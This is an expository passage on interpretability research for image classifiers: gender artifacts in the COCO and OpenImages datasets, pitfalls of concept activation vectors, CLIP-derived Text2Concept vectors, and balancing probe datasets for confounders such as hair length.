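Even with undisputed labels, photographs of women and men differ in ways unrelated to the people's bodies. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured these differences in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. They took gender from captions for COCO and from annotators' judgments of how people presented themselves for OpenImages.

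They removed parts of the photographs and trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, to predict gender from what was left. They trained and tested a separate network for each kind of removal. These are the results for COCO:

| What the network could see | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.934 |
| Only the person | 0.927 |
| Everything except the person, whose outline remained visible | 0.796 |
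| Only the person's silhouette | 0.748 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the person | 0.708 |
| Only 17 points marking the person's pose | 0.648 |
| The whole picture, shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels | 0.592 |
| Only the rectangle, without the person in it | 0.580 |

Simpler classifiers could predict gender too. One scored 0.754 when given only a list of which objects, out of 80 kinds, were in the picture. Skateboards, ties and snowboards counted towards "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears towards "female". Another scored 0.580 when given only the picture's average red, green and blue values. Meister and colleagues suggest that colour helps because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are close to the camera and have lighter skin.

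The results for OpenImages were similar, at 0.631 with a rectangle covering the person and 0.591 for average colour. A network trained on COCO with the rectangle in place still reached 0.607 on OpenImages, so the signals are not specific to one dataset.

The size of the rectangle that hid each person still gave a clue to gender, because women filled 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. This accounts for some of the 0.708 score, but probably not most of it, since the rectangle alone reached only 0.580.

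The labelling could also have added to the signal. The people who wrote COCO's captions saw the whole picture, and they may have written "man" for a distant, bundled-up figure because of the snowboard. Similarly, Khan and Fu cite research showing that people judge race partly from signs of education. Checking this for gender would require captions written by people who saw only the cropped figure.

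Meister and colleagues conclude that the output of a gender classifier is a nearly incoherent concept. They suggest it may predict the gender expression of the person most likely to hold an umbrella. This describes the networks given images without the person fairly well. It fits the network given the full images less well, because removing the background lowered the score by only 0.007. Most of the information in the background is apparently redundant once the person is visible. A network can still use redundant information, however, and these scores don't show which information it used.

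A probe is most likely to rely on the background when the images show whole scenes. A "female" probe fitted to pictures like COCO's could reach an AUROC of 0.7 without detecting any part of a person. To estimate how much of a score might come from the background, researchers can cover the people in the probe dataset and fit a second probe to the same layer. Face datasets are safer because tight crops leave little background, but differences in lighting, make-up or hair remain.

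Removing the signals from the pictures is much harder. Meister and colleagues examined a method that trains a second network to erase whatever reveals gender, and found that 76.8% of the erased pixels were in the background. If people cover about 15% of the picture, then by these figures the method erased roughly 35% of the person and 20% of the background, so it did concentrate on the person. Meister and colleagues take the 76.8% as evidence that such methods mainly remove the scene, but it is high partly because most of the picture is background. Another task might still need the part of the background that was erased.

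### Changing only the negatives

The choice of example pictures can change a concept vector even when the labels stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues showing that concept activation vectors are sensitive to the choice of probe dataset, and they add a case in which only the negative examples changed.

They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and reached an AUROC of 0.91. They then fitted vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular vascular structures, using 70 expert-labelled pictures per concept. The probes were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negatives were random skin pictures, and 60% to 75% accurate when the negatives were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Probes for irrelevant features of the photograph, such as a ruler or dark corners, were 80% to 90% accurate.

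The medical signs seem to have been harder to read from the network than the diagnosis they were supposed to explain, although accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable. This makes explanations based on those signs doubtful, because the network may have reached its diagnosis in some other way.

The better negatives also had a strange side effect. Vectors with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular vascular structures, became more similar to each other than to the other vectors. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because both had the same negatives. With the vector between two averages, the effect is easy to reproduce. Put the average picture with regular structures at (1, 0) and the average with irregular ones at (−1, 0):

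| Average of the shared negatives | Vector for "regular" | Vector for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, −3) | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 0.8 |

In the second row, both vectors mostly point away from the negatives. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the medical vectors don't represent the signs they are named after and that nobody should interpret their TCAV scores. This conclusion may be too strong. Regular and irregular vascular structures are both vascular structures, so two vectors fitted against skin without such structures should have something in common. Reading either vector as a measure of regularity would be a mistake, because that requires a relative vector.

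For the same reason, if the researcher fitted the vectors for "nurse" and "CEO" using landscape images as the negative examples, similarity between the two vectors is not evidence that the network associates the two jobs.

### Entanglement, position and layers

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept's vector entangled if it also responds to another concept. For example, the vector **v** for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if **a** · **v** is larger for pictures with triangles than for pictures without them. In the Elements experiments, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and almost the same when every triangle was red and nothing else was.

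Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point in opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Similarly, in a dataset with one race label per face, a vector for "Black" may partly mean "not White". A change in a class score along that vector could then come from either meaning.

A vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the picture. To check this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the vector's numbers by position again, reversing the flattening, and compute the length of the part at each position (i, j):

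S(i, j) = √(Σ_c v_ijc²),

where c runs over the feature maps. Take a layer with two positions, left and right, and two feature maps. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, S is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and activations on the right have no effect on the score. Vectors fitted to pictures with stripes on one side had just this kind of pattern. They could also produce different TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles on the left", "stripes on the left" had a high score, while "stripes on the right" often had no significant effect.

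In the melanoma network, the vector for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the probe more accurate but barely changed this pattern, so the network itself may represent the top border differently from the others. A "CEO" vector fitted to head-and-shoulders portraits could depend on a tie being at the bottom centre and miss the tie of someone standing farther away.

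Vectors for one concept in different layers are not interchangeable either. For two vectors **v**₁ and **v**₂ to be consistent, adding **v**₁ in the earlier layer would have to have the same effect as adding **v**₂ in the later one:

f(**a** + **v**₁) = f(**a**) + **v**₂ for every picture,

where f stands for the computation between the layers. A single step that replaces negative values with zero is enough to break this. Adding 0.5 to an activation of 1 raises the result by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to an activation of −1 changes nothing. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if f is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with period **v**₁, which they consider unlikely in practice. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the mismatch was smaller than for random vectors, but it remained even when they optimised **v**₂ to reduce it. They speculate that each layer represents a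 different component of the concept.

Besides testing several layers, they recommend two inexpensive checks:

- Compute the similarities between vectors for related concepts, and see whether they match what one would expect. "Female" and "lipstick" may well be similar, but "female" and "indoors" should not be.
- Plot S(i, j) to see whether the vector depends on position.

These checks require a researcher to know which concepts to compare. For example, they would reveal that a "female" vector depends on picture brightness only if someone had also fitted a vector for brightness.

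### Concept vectors from words

Describing a concept in words avoids having to choose example pictures. *Text2Concept*, by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, does this with CLIP, which learned to place pictures and matching captions close together in one space. The method inserts the concept into templates such as "a photo of …", encodes the resulting phrases with CLIP's text encoder and averages the encodings to get a vector **t**.

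The network under study doesn't share CLIP's space, so they run ImageNet pictures through both and train a linear layer to predict CLIP's activations for a picture from the network's activations **a**. With W for the layer's weights and **c** for its constants, a picture's score for the concept is the cosine similarity between **t** and W**a** + **c**. Leaving aside the scaling to length one, this is

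**t** · (W**a** + **c**) = (Wᵀ**t**) · **a** + **t** · **c**.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the network's activations plus a constant, as in a linear probe. Wᵀ**t** therefore acts as a concept activation vector, even though no one collected images of the concept.

The method's scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet predicted 28 attributes in a labelled dataset with an overall AUROC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Vision transformers trained without any class labels sorted pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy.

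But the vector **t** still depends on example pictures, which now come from CLIP's training data. If most of the pictures that appeared with the word "CEO" showed men in suits, **t** for "CEO" will point towards men in suits. Goh and colleagues found associations of this kind in CLIP's image encoder. A researcher who fits a probe to 50 example pictures can inspect them all first, which isn't possible with the hundreds of millions of captions used to train a text encoder.

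The linear layer can also add errors. Suppose the network under study has an activation for aprons but nothing that distinguishes women's faces from men's. If most people with aprons in ImageNet are women, the layer can best predict CLIP's "female" direction from the apron activation. The resulting "female" vector would give a man in an apron the same score as a woman in one. The researcher would see a reasonable AUROC and might conclude that the network represents gender.

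A low score is also ambiguous, because CLIP may not connect the word with the right pictures, as in Ghildyal and colleagues' test of "painterly". A text-derived "painterly" vector would probably fail even in a network that represents brushwork well. Text-derived vectors are convenient for searching through many candidate labels, but a researcher still needs labelled pictures to test whether a vector for "female" or "CEO" is reliable, and those pictures have all the problems described earlier.

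### Balancing gender and hair length

Researchers can deal with a known correlate by balancing the pictures. Suppose a probe dataset for "female" has 100 women and 100 men, and hair length matches the stereotype for 90% of them:

| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 90 |

If 90 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men in the example images have long hair, a probe that detects only long hair correctly classifies 90 women and 90 men, or 90% of the pictures. Its accuracy would be the same on held-out pictures with the same mix, and shuffling the labels would not reveal that it detects hair rather than gender.

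Now the researcher collects more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men, and uses 50 of each combination:

| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 50 |
| Men | 50 | 50 |

The hair probe is now right for the 50 long-haired women and the 50 short-haired men, which is 100 of 200 pictures, or 50%. A probe that classified 85% of people correctly from their faces, whatever their hair, would score 85% on both sets, but it would score lower than the hair probe on the first set.

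Balancing the training pictures also changes the vector. If long hair is scored 1 and short hair 0, the averages in the first set are 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, so the vector from the men's average to the women's has a hair component of 0.8. In the second set, both averages are 0.5 and the component is zero. Balancing helps a maximum-margin probe less, because the pictures near its boundary may still be unbalanced.

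If no more pictures are available, the researcher can balance the set by discarding some from the larger groups. The first set has only 10 short-haired women and 10 long-haired men, so this leaves 40 of its 200 pictures. On a test set that small, random guessing will get at least 26 right (65%) about one time in 25. Giving each picture in the two large groups a weight of 1/9 avoids discarding any, but the result still depends heavily on the 20 pictures in the small groups.

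Balancing hair length also doesn't balance make-up. If 80% of the women and 5% of the men wear make-up, regardless of hair length, a probe that detects only make-up will be right for 87.5% of the balanced set. Balancing hair length, make-up and gender together takes eight groups of pictures, and balancing five yes-or-no features along with gender takes 64. Krug and Stober had 126 groups before considering hair, and splitting their smallest group by hair length would leave at most 11 photographs of each length for a balanced comparison.
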